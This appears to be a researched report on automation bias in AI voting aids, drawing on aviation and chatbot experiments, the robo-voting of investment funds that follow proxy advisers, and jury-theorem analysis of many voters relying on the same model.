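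### Following bad advice and missing what the aid leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without adequate checking. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing something because the aid didn't include it. Suppose Measure 12 would cap rents, but not for new tenants. If Marta's aid lists new tenants as covered and she votes yes partly for that reason, she has made a commission error. If the aid includes nothing about new tenants and she never finds out that the cap excludes them, she has made an omission error.

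*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes some of the founding experiments. In one, eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

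| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, but their checking added very little. They would have got 88 of the 100 events right by following it every time. They avoided between five and six of its twelve errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so checking gained them less than one correct event.

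On average, the students estimated that the aid gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these results. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task. Voters could likewise know that chatbots make mistakes and still leave the checking to a chatbot.

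Omission errors are a particular problem for mismatch flags. If the tool flags five of Marta's thirty votes, she may assume the other twenty-five have no mismatch. A developer who reduces false alarms by showing fewer warnings could make this worse, because the tool would miss more mismatched votes and Marta might be more confident in the votes it didn't flag.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They attributed both kinds of error to how people divide their attention, and found that both experts and novices make them. A political scientist with a long ballot might therefore do no better than Marta.

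### Experiments with AI advice

People also accept wrong answers from chatbots. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a phone and a case cost $110 together and the phone costs $100 more than the case, most people first think the case costs $10, but it costs $5. Participants could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

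Participants accepted the chatbot's correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term*. People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence 11.7 percent higher than people without it did. Across all three experiments, participants accepted 73.2 percent of the wrong answers and overruled 19.7 percent, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The wrong answers were unusually tempting, so these rates may overstate how often people accept a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

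Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without thinking it through. They think this can be rational when the AI performs better than you do. Marta may sensibly follow a good aid on contests she knows nothing about, but she would probably follow a bad one almost as readily.

A hiring experiment is closer to voting, because choosing between candidates involves more judgement than solving a puzzle. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 Americans to screen applicants for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Without recommendations, participants showed little racial bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the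 time. Moderately biased recommendations also affected their choices.

When two job applicants are similar, following a recommendation may be reasonable each time, since either could do the job. The bias in the recommendations shows up only across many choices. A voter who uses an aid to choose between similar candidates for the water board likewise wouldn't see the bias by looking at her own contest.

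### Why the agreement rate cannot show who is checking

The share of recommendations that voters reject is very little evidence of whether they check them, though a company might defend its aid by showing that voters reject a tenth. Suppose Marta and her neighbour each get 100 recommendations on yes-or-no contests over several elections, and 10 of each person's recommendations are wrong, meaning that they conflict with that person's informed values.

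| | Marta | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations confirmed, of 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations confirmed, of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Agreement with the aid | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Final votes that fit the voter's values, of 100 | 96 | 82 |

Marta rejects eight of the ten wrong recommendations. Her neighbour rejects just as many recommendations overall, but only one of those he rejects is wrong. He confirms 90 percent of the right recommendations and 90 percent of the wrong ones, so he is no more likely to confirm a recommendation when it is right. If he had confirmed everything, 90 of his votes would have fit his values instead of 82.

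A better measure compares how often a voter confirms right and wrong recommendations:

checking = share of right recommendations confirmed − share of wrong recommendations confirmed

Marta scores 98 − 20 = 78 points, and her neighbour scores 90 − 90 = 0. The acceptance rates that Gizmodo reports from Shaw and Nave's work give 93 − 80 = 13 points, much closer to the neighbour's score than to Marta's.

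Very high agreement with an aid doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a voter who checks perfectly will agree 99 percent of the time with an aid that is right 99 percent of the time. Some regulators of automated decisions treat very high agreement as a sign that the machine is deciding alone. Such agreement is a reasonable ground for an investigation, but the investigation still has to find out what people do when the recommendation is wrong.

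Agreement between voters can be misleading too. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about people who review labels suggested by software. Researchers often judge such work by how much the reviewers agree, but reviewers who saw the same suggestions may agree because they accepted the same mistakes. So if thousands of voters confirm a recommendation to vote yes on Measure 12, their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendation was good.

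### What makes people check less

Workload has the clearest effect. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did for Skitka's students. A voter with thirty contests on her ballot has a similar problem, since checking Measure 12 leaves her less time for the school board. The evidence on time pressure alone is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit generally reduced accuracy, but people relied heavily on the chatbot anyway.

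A run of good advice also makes people less careful. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. American ballots usually list prominent races before obscure ones. Marta could therefore see sensible recommendations for governor and senator, which she can easily judge, before she reaches the water board, where she and the aid both have less information.

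Fluent explanations can make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that they make language models' advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI tools that look for security flaws in software, cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation that quotes the sentence limiting the cap to sitting tenants is easy to check against the official guide. An explanation that the cap would discourage builders may sound just as convincing, but Marta would have to study housing economics to check it.

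Low stakes are another plausible cause, but the evidence for this is weaker. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so Marta has little personal reason to spend an hour catching one error. But Beck and colleagues found that paying people for good performance had no consistent effect, which suggests that raising the stakes may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Voters who cast a secret ballot don't have to justify their choices to anyone.

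People's attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in Beck's experiment, where sceptics caught more errors, but trust in AI did not predict who followed the advice in the moral advice experiments. Scepticism may help mainly when there is an error to find, because a sceptic can check a number against its source but cannot settle a moral dilemma that way. Sceptics are also probably less likely to use a voting aid, so its users may include few of the people who would check it best.

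### Green's case against relying on a human check

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that a human check can do harm even when the person doing it means well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't catch the algorithms' errors, though the policies assume they can. The human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without correcting it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the person who approved the decision.

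Green's argument applies fairly directly to a company that offers pre-filled ballots. The company could truthfully say that every voter confirmed her own ballot, and if its recommendations favoured one side, it could say that voters were free to change them. Confirmation would then protect the company better than it protects Marta. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, reports that Green has also pointed out that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Voters with long ballots are in much the same position.

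One reply is that people sometimes do catch errors. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode a risk-scoring tool when its scores were wrong. A voter should be able to do the same when she has information the aid lacks. Marta can check a recommendation on Measure 12 against what her neighbour told her and how much she cares about new housing, but she has nothing similar to check a recommendation on the water board against.

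Skitka's students did better with their unreliable aid than without it. Because their checking contributed almost nothing, this result supports having the aid but not relying on users to check it.

A better reply is that Green is writing about officials who make decisions about other people. A government should have to show that its decisions about someone's benefits or bail are sound, but Marta doesn't have to prove to anyone that she votes well. Taking away her final say because she checks recommendations badly would be wrong, and it would turn the aid into a proxy. This reply supports her right to confirm a recommendation, but not the company's claim that her confirmation makes the recommendation safe.

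Green proposes making agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, show evidence that the proposed human check works, and submit both to public review. Under an equivalent rule for voting aids, companies could not advertise confirmation as a safeguard until they had tested how many wrong recommendations voters confirm.

### Designs that make voters check

The simplest improvement is to make rejecting a recommendation as easy as confirming it. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct the ones they flagged. The extra work made people accept more wrong figures. A pre-filled ballot has the same flaw, because only changing a vote takes extra work. Leaving every contest blank until the voter marks it would make following a recommendation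 take as much work as rejecting it.

The aid could also withhold its recommendation until the voter has made a choice, so Marta would mark yes or no on Measure 12 before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this order reduces over-reliance. It also gives Marta a first opinion to compare with the advice, which she would otherwise lack in obscure contests. The drawback is that she has to think about each contest before getting help, and a voter who knows nothing about the water board may just guess and then defend the guess.

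The aid should therefore let her answer "I don't know" before it shows a recommendation. The order may matter because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. On a ballot, someone who would have skipped a contest might instead vote for the aid's guess. She may want help with exactly those contests, but she should notice that she is relying on the aid.

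The aid could also give reasons without a verdict. In the moral advice experiments, people followed a bare verdict about as readily as one with good reasons, so removing the verdict would remove the part they follow most easily. The reasons would still influence Marta, because she can guess the verdict from three arguments for yes and none for no. Showing the best arguments on both sides is fairer, but it gives voters more to read, and someone who wanted help with thirty contests may be no closer to deciding how to vote.

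CivicChats, the chatbot for ballot measures, is built on the view that "endorsements replace deliberation rather than facilitate it", as one of its makers told the University of Chicago. The team plans to compare it with sources other than chatbots on how well voters understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, and how well they justify their positions. Until those results are available, the case for giving voters reasons and opposing arguments rests mostly on research about other tasks. The comparison also won't show how many wrong recommendations voters would catch, because CivicChats doesn't make recommendations.

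The tool could measure rubber-stamping directly by occasionally recommending a vote that clearly conflicts with what Marta has said and recording whether she rejects it. On a real ballot this is dangerous, because she might submit the wrong vote before the tool corrected her. A practice ballot would avoid that risk, but she might be more careful if she knew it was a test.

Practice with planted errors could also teach her to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of 450 participants got a 20-cent bonus and an instant message saying whether their answer was right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because they got both the bonus and the feedback, we can't tell which worked. The feedback is more likely, because bonuses alone had no consistent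 effect in Beck's experiment, although the two tasks were quite different.

Warnings and instructions help much less. In a second flight experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions to some students, and told some that they must verify every instruction. Neither had a significant effect. Students who had automation bias explained to them in advance followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, instead of 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events. Short lessons may not work as well for chatbots. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, Puppart and Aru found that a brief AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance.

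A forced pause would probably help less than hoped, for the same reason as the word "Verify". It would give Marta time to check but no reason to, and she could look at her phone instead. A twenty-second pause on each of thirty contests would also add ten minutes to her voting time.

In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone, possibly because people put in less effort when they share responsibility. A second AI system seems more promising if it answers separately and the tool shows Marta only the contests on which the two systems disagree, because she would then know where to look. But if both systems made the same mistake, their agreement would reassure her about a recommendation she ought to question.

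### When checking drives voters away

Some voters will stop using an aid that keeps prompting them to think. Whether this harms them depends on how good the aid is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a voter on her own would choose the vote that fits her values in 21 of 30 contests, while a sound aid would recommend it in 27 and a slanted aid in 15. Suppose also that the extra checking steps lead her to catch a third of the aid's errors without rejecting any good advice.

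| Votes that fit her values, of 30 | Sound aid | Slanted aid |
|---|---|---|
| She confirms everything | 27 | 15 |
| She goes through the checking steps | 28 | 20 |
| She gives up on the aid | 21 | 21 |

With a sound aid, each voter who stays gains one good vote and each voter who leaves loses six, so the checking steps do more harm than good if more than one voter in seven leaves. With a slanted aid, the steps help everyone, including the voters they drive away.

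If a chatbot aid is made as demanding as a party platform, the voters who stop using it may be the ones who would gain most from sound advice. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) points out that voting advice applications already attract more educated and politically interested people, and that party platforms take some knowledge to use. She thinks chatbots could reach other voters because they answer almost any question at the user's level. In Atkinson and Saproza's German study, the predicted benefit of Gemini's advice was largest for people with the least interest in politics.

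Researchers don't seem to have measured how many voters would abandon an aid because of checking steps. Until they do, it is probably better to ask voters for an answer in advance on a few contests than on all thirty. The aid could choose contests where its advice depends on a conflict between two of the voter's goals, such as Marta's wishes for secure tenants and new housing, because she can judge such conflicts better than the software can. This only works if the aid detects the conflict, and it won't detect one it has misinterpreted.

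### What carries over to a long ballot

Voters have fewer chances than pilots or hiring managers to become complacent through practice. The students in Skitka's experiment saw about a hundred events in little more than an hour, while Marta may use a voting aid once a year. But if the aid is the same chatbot that helps her with recipes and work emails, a year of useful answers to easy questions could make her trust its advice on Measure 12, even though she has never seen it give voting advice before.

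Marta also has less to check the advice against. The students had gauges that were always right, on the same screen as the aid, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Her nearest equivalent is the official voter guide, which takes much longer to read and doesn't tell her which vote fits her values. On the other hand, a voter with a postal ballot can take several days and ask other people for their views, and she may care more about the result than a student earning course credit cares about a simulated flight. Investors who vote at many company meetings are a closer comparison, since some of them simply adopt the adviser's recommendation as their vote, a practice known as robo-voting.

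The biggest difference is feedback. Half of the participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment found out at once when they had accepted a wrong answer, and a pilot who follows a bad instruction may find out soon afterwards. Marta may never learn that her aid misadvised her, so she can't become more careful after a mistake. A developer who watches every confirmation can't tell her either, because a confirmation looks the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

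An aid could still give Marta feedback about facts before she submits her ballot. For example, it could ask whether Measure 12 would limit the rent of someone who moves in next year. If she answered yes, it could show her the sentence in the official guide that says new tenants are excluded and let her reconsider. That would catch some misunderstandings, including ones the aid had caused by leaving something out. But the company behind the recommendation would also choose which facts to ask about, and factual questions can't settle whether protecting current tenants is worth the risk of losing rental flats.

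## What happened when investors were given voting recommendations?

In 2021, about a third of American mutual fund companies voted almost exactly as an adviser or a company's own management recommended. But most funds now get advice based on voting rules they chose themselves, and funds are more likely to vote by hand when a vote is disputed. For decades, investors have received recommendations they could override, so their voting records show what happens when people confirm advice year after year, which the laboratory experiments on automation bias could not show.

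### How a fund votes

Shareholders elect company boards, vote on executives' pay, and decide on proposals from other shareholders. Institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, own about 70 percent of publicly traded shares, according to law professor Paul Rose's report on shareholder voting for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. A fund with shares in thousands of companies has thousands of ballots to fill in. Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018, according to *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by John Matsusaka and Chong Shu. Its corporate governance team had 20 people in early 2017, according to figures cited by corporate lawyer Frank Placenti. Each person on a team of that size would have to decide about 34 items every working day.

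Many investors therefore hire a proxy adviser. Despite the name, an adviser can give advice without holding a proxy, which in company law is the authority to vote someone else's shares. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 percent of the American market. They research the items, recommend votes, and run online platforms where their clients vote.

The platform fills in each client's ballot with the recommended votes, which is called pre-population, and someone at the fund can change any of them. If the client has chosen automatic submission, the platform submits the ballot before the deadline unless someone intervenes. Pre-population alone would give a citizen a pre-filled ballot, and adding automatic submission would give them an AI proxy. Funds can choose either on the same platform.

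In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly said that many investment managers use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes. Daly directs the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but was speaking for himself. Managers can override the default, he said, but doing so takes effort. He said some also vote on matters irrelevant to their strategy because voting seems safer than not voting.

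Daly accepts that the SEC contributed to this. In 2004 its staff indicated in letters that managers with a conflict of interest could avoid it by leaving the vote to an adviser, and managers came to see following advice as legal protection. The staff withdrew the letters in 2018.

### How many investors just follow the advice

How common robo-voting appears to be depends on who measures it and how. The American Council for Capital Formation, a think tank funded by corporations, looked for managers whose votes nearly always agreed with ISS and commissioned Placenti's paper reporting the results. Chong Shu (2020), then a doctoral student in finance, sent the SEC an estimate based on funds he had identified as ISS customers. He and Matsusaka later studied more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds. The data company Proxy Insight asked investors how they voted, according to IR Magazine's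 *Only one in five investors vote based on proxy advisers’ policies*.

| Source | Investors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placenti | Asset managers, records to 2018 | 175 agreed with ISS 95 percent of the time, and 82 of them 99 percent |
| Rose | Institutional investors, 2020 | 114 voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis, about 6 percent fewer than in 2019 |
| Shu | Mutual fund customers of ISS | 12 percent followed ISS "blindly" in 2006 and 23 percent in 2017 |
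| CLS Blue Sky Blog | Mutual fund companies, 2021 | 33 percent voted with an adviser or management at least 99 percent of the time |
| IR Magazine | 1,086 investors in a survey | 20.6 percent said they used an adviser's voting policy |

The count of 175 managers is the weakest evidence of rubber-stamping. Investors support management more than 90 percent of the time, so two investors can agree on most votes without either following the other. If ISS sides with management on 95 of 100 items, a fund that always votes with management will agree with ISS 95 percent of the time, even if it never reads ISS's recommendations. Matsusaka and Shu did find that 6 percent of fund companies nearly always voted with management. But coincidence is a poor explanation for the 82 managers with 99 percent agreement, because the Council checked shareholder proposals separately and found agreement just as high.

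Shu had a better way to separate influence from coincidence. American mutual funds must publish their votes, and Shu could tell from the layout and wording of their reports which adviser's platform they used. He then compared ISS's customers with other investors voting on the same items. When ISS opposed a director, its customers were 17 percent more likely than other investors to vote against that director in 2012, and 27 percent more likely in 2017.

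Customers may have chosen ISS because they already shared its views, so Shu also looked at fund companies that joined or left its platform. Agreement with ISS on disputed director elections rose by 22 percent among 32 companies after they joined and fell by 20 percent among 46 after they left. This is fairly good evidence that the advice changed votes, although some companies may have switched because their views were changing anyway.

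Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Shu lists several studies, including one from 2015 by Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry, that found ISS could influence 19 to 25 percent of votes. Another group put the figure at 6 to 10 percent.

The survey is more reassuring, since 70.9 percent of investors said they voted by their own policies. But these investors have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, so they have a reason not to admit leaving their votes to someone else. An investor with its own policy can also still confirm every recommendation based on it without looking.

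Companies complain that votes arrive too soon after a recommendation for anyone to have considered it. Placenti's law firm and three others surveyed 100 companies, of which 35 had received a recommendation against their board's position. These companies reported that in the 2017 season, an average of 19.3 percent of the total vote arrived within three business days of an adverse ISS recommendation and agreed with it. The sample was small and not random, and companies have an obvious interest in making the advisers look careless. Still, quick voting leaves less time to correct an adviser's mistakes before the platform submits the vote. Between 2016 and September 2018, 94 companies filed formal objections alleging 90 factual or analytical errors in advisers' reports.

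### When following advice makes sense

Defenders of robo-voting argue that it lets funds with little information vote their preferences at low cost. At an SEC meeting in 2018, the heads of ISS and Glass Lewis said that more than 80% of the voting they handled followed their clients' own policies. If so, a fund that accepts every recommendation may just be applying its own rules.

*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses Glass Lewis's own records of shareholder meetings from 2011 to 2017. About 80 percent of funds in those records received custom advice. Some clients make a few changes to the adviser's standard policy, the benchmark, while others replace nearly all of it. Placenti says that many custom policies differ only slightly from the benchmark. On average, though, custom recommendations differed from it on more than 20 percent of ballots. Since one ballot can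 cover many items, the share of individual votes that differed was presumably smaller.

Hu and colleagues explain the demand for custom advice with a simple model, in which a fund's benefit from a yes vote is proportional to

*X* + *βY*

Here *X* is the part of the benefit that all shareholders care about, *Y* is a part that only some of them care about, and *β* is how much *Y* matters to this fund. Nobody knows *X* or *Y* exactly. The benchmark recommendation is based on an estimate of *X*, while a custom recommendation is based on an estimate of the whole sum.

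Suppose a director sits on so many boards that she has little time for this one, so *X* is −2. Her board oversees environmental risks well, so *Y* is 3. The benchmark recommendation is to vote no. A fund with a *β* of 1 gets −2 + 3 = 1, so it should vote yes. A fund that cares half as much has a *β* of 0.5 and gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it should vote no.

A fund can also do its own research, but both research and custom advice cost money. In the model, custom advice is worth buying only if the fund's views differ enough from the adviser's, it owns shares in many companies, and its average stake is large enough. A fund with a tiny stake gains little from a better result and is unlikely to change the outcome of a vote, so it may be sensible for that fund to follow the benchmark recommendations without checking them, even if they are sometimes wrong.

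Marta has an even smaller stake in Measure 12, with one vote among many thousands. Her ballot also has only thirty contests, so a detailed voting policy would save her much less work than it saves a fund with shares in thousands of companies. A chatbot could spare her the work of writing the policy by inferring her views from earlier conversations, but then she might never review the policy it was using.

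### Where funds pay attention

Glass Lewis's records also show whether the platform submitted a ballot automatically or someone at the fund submitted it by hand. Hu and colleagues treat manual submission as a sign of attention, although someone can press "submit" without reading anything. Funds without custom advice did depart from the benchmark more often on ballots they submitted by hand, even when the researchers compared the same fund's votes at the same company in different years.

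Funds were much more likely to vote by hand when there was a fight over control of the board, a special meeting, or an adviser's recommendation against management. Manual voting rose sharply when a company had its first contentious meeting. Funds seem to treat an adviser's objection to management as a signal to look more closely, and Shu cites a similar description from BlackRock's head of corporate governance. A mismatch flag is supposed to work in much the same way, though the people responding to advisers' objections are professionals.

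Custom advice seems to have two opposite effects on attention. Funds with custom advice reacted more strongly to contentious meetings, perhaps because they had more time left for them. But they were less likely to vote by hand than funds in the same company without it. Even the ballots that the platform submitted automatically for them departed substantially from the benchmark, by as much as 50 percent on environmental, social and governance proposals, because the funds had expressed their disagreement in advance through their rules.

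A fund may disagree with the standard advice on half of its disputed votes and still accept everything its own adviser recommends. This is a problem for research that treats such disagreement as a sign of active voting, as Hu and colleagues say Iliev and Lowry's study did.

It also suggests that personalized advice would not stop rubber-stamping. Some of Glass Lewis's clients choose a ready-made policy, such as its Catholic, environmental or public pension policy, instead of writing their own. These clients' votes are highly ideological and mostly automatic. If Marta spent an evening telling an aid what she wants from housing policy, its recommendations would probably fit her better than a party slate does, but she might then feel that she had already done the thinking and confirm all thirty.

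In 2019 the SEC asked whether platforms should disable pre-populated or automatic votes on contested matters, or when a company had responded to the voting advice. According to Rose, it decided not to require this in 2020 because of the time pressure and extra cost for investors. Hu and colleagues think a ban on these votes could reduce research, since staff who had to submit every ballot by hand would have less time for the important ones. They base this prediction on their model and on how funds already divide their attention, not on an actual ban, but it is still a good reason to be careful about making citizens mark every contest from scratch. Marta might spend so long copying down recommendations for minor offices that she hardly looks at Measure 12.

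### Changes to proxy advice since 2025

In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would give up its single benchmark policy. Politicians and companies were accusing proxy advisers of pushing their own ideology, and The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025) suggested that the change might reduce some of this criticism. From September 2027, clients will choose among four perspectives, according to Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026). These range from one that is more flexible about how a company is run if its shareholders have earned good returns to one that gives the most weight to long-term sustainability. The benchmark will remain available for the 2027 season.

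Glass Lewis's four perspectives make its values easier to see, but Glass Lewis still writes all four. Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026) explains that Glass Lewis drew them from investors' published policies and checked them against the voting records of more than 2,000 funds. That is more evidence than most designers of a voting aid could offer for their choice of values. The law firm also reports that Glass Lewis sees advances in AI as one reason more customization is now possible. ISS has gone further in one respect by launching research services that make no recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025).

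JPMorgan's asset management arm has replaced outside advisers with its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. It had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting systems, and in January 2026 it also stopped using the advisers to manage its votes, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. An internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes it as a tool for collecting and analysing data, but lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, citing The Wall Street Journal, say it will also give portfolio managers recommendations (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026).

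JPMorgan now controls the tool that advises it, so it has less reason to worry that an outsider is steering its votes. Few citizens could build their own tool. Controlling the tool does not by itself make portfolio managers check its advice, and JPMorgan does not seem to have published how often they reject it.

Daly recommends AI to other managers too. He imagines an agent that reads hundreds of company documents, compares them with the manager's stated values, and produces recommendations almost for free. He says people need to review its output. But he thinks managers already find it hard to review recommendations from human advisers, and making recommendations cheaper doesn't make them easier to review.

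The SEC has had trouble regulating the advisers. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that proxy voting advice is not a "solicitation" of votes, which removed the SEC's main legal basis for overseeing it, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). In December, President Trump ordered the SEC to consider other ways to regulate the firms. The Labor Department said in April 2026 that advisers may owe a legal duty to members of the pension plans they advise. In August, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some reassurance about antitrust law.

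Several states also passed laws that require advisers to disclose more when they recommend a vote against management. Courts have temporarily blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma but have not made final rulings. The advisers argue that their recommendations are protected speech, and that the laws discriminate by viewpoint because they don't place the same burden on advice in favour of management. If that argument succeeds, a law that required warnings on an AI voting aid only when it recommended one side would probably fail for the same reason.

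Voters can also respond to an unmanageable ballot by voting on less of it. Daly told managers that not voting makes sense in many situations, such as when a fund picks shares by a formula that doesn't depend on who sits on the board. In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed letting state law and companies' own documents determine the role of shareholder proposals, which could mean fewer items to vote on. A citizen can already leave the water board race blank, and an aid could remind her of that option when neither of them has much information about the race.

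### How citizens differ from funds

Like funds, citizens have long ballots, little chance of changing the result, and less work to do if they accept a default. These similarities make it likely that some citizens would robo-vote, but we can't infer from them how many would.

Fund managers have a duty to their clients that has no equivalent for citizens. They vote with other people's money and may have to justify each vote to those clients, which is partly why they vote on matters they don't care about and use an adviser's recommendation as protection. Marta has no clients, so she doesn't need that protection. But the duty also gives managers a reason to check the advice, which Marta lacks because nobody will ask whether she checked it.

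The largest funds also pay people to study votes. BlackRock's governance team had 31 members in early 2017. Matsusaka and Shu found that robo-voting funds tend to be smaller, which fits the idea that funds check more when they can afford to. Placenti's figures seem to contradict this, since large and small managers appear equally often among those that nearly always agree with ISS. One reason may be that his list includes public pension funds, which Matsusaka and Shu left out, and they suspect that robo-voting is common among pension funds.

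Most citizens are closer to a small fund than to BlackRock, but each citizen's vote counts equally. Company votes are weighted by shares, so the third of fund companies that robo-voted in 2021 cast less than 2 percent of the shares. The shares cast by robo-voters exceeded the winning margin in under 2 percent of company elections. If a third of the citizens who voted on Measure 12 confirmed a recommendation without checking it, they would cast a third of the votes.

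It would also be much harder to detect this. Shu could measure robo-voting only because mutual funds publish every vote. The secret ballot rightly rules this out for citizens, so researchers would depend on surveys, experiments and whatever records the aids' makers chose to share.

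## What happens when many voters consult the same few models?

When many voters rely on the same model, its mistakes can push their votes in the same direction instead of cancelling out, and no voter can see this from her own advice. Leaving the decision to voters still greatly reduces the damage, as long as they give the advice little weight. Under plausible assumptions, an adviser biased toward one party and used by 30 percent of voters would gain that party 0.12 percentage points, while a proxy with the same bias would gain it 3 points.

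### Why scattered mistakes cancel

Suppose 100,000 people vote on Measure 12. With full information, 52,000 would vote yes and 48,000 no. Each voter independently has a 10 percent chance of voting the wrong way by her own standards. On average, 5,200 supporters vote no by mistake and 4,800 opponents vote yes. The measure still passes with about 51,600 votes, and the total will seldom differ from that by more than 200.

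These voters make about 10,000 mistakes without changing the result. But if the only mistakes come from supporters misled by an adviser, 2,001 are enough to defeat the measure.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a related result in 1785. His jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters are equally likely to be right, are right more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of choosing correctly rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if three voters are each right two times out of three, all three are right in 8 cases out of 27 and exactly two are right in another 12, so the majority is right 74 percent of the time. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) gives figures for larger groups. If each voter is right only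 51 percent of the time, a group of 250 chooses correctly 62 percent of the time, and a group of 10,000 chooses correctly 98 percent of the time.

The theorem assumes that one option is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that critics doubt this is true of political choices. Marta and her landlord may vote differently on Measure 12 and both be right. Mistakes can still cancel out as they do in the first example, because a mistake there is a vote that doesn't fit the voter's own values. But this works only if the two sides make mistakes at similar rates.

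### What a shared adviser does to a majority

A secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes are also correlated when they have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence. Marta and a stranger can each confirm a recommendation alone and still make the same mistake because they used the same chatbot.

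Jury theorists often represent this with an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with probability π and otherwise ignores. If voters are right with probability *p* on their own and the leader is wrong, then

share of votes that are right = (1 − π) × *p*

In a large electorate, the majority is almost certainly wrong when π exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) generalizes this limit to choices with more than two options.

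| How often voters are right on their own | Share of copiers above which a wrong adviser decides the result |
|---|---|
| 51 percent | 2 percent |
| 55 percent | 9 percent |
| 60 percent | 17 percent |
| 70 percent | 29 percent |

This much copying would be hard to notice by comparing voters with each other. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate, π². With 30 percent copying, the correlation is only 0.09, yet a wrong adviser would lead the majority to the wrong choice even if voters are right 70 percent of the time on their own.

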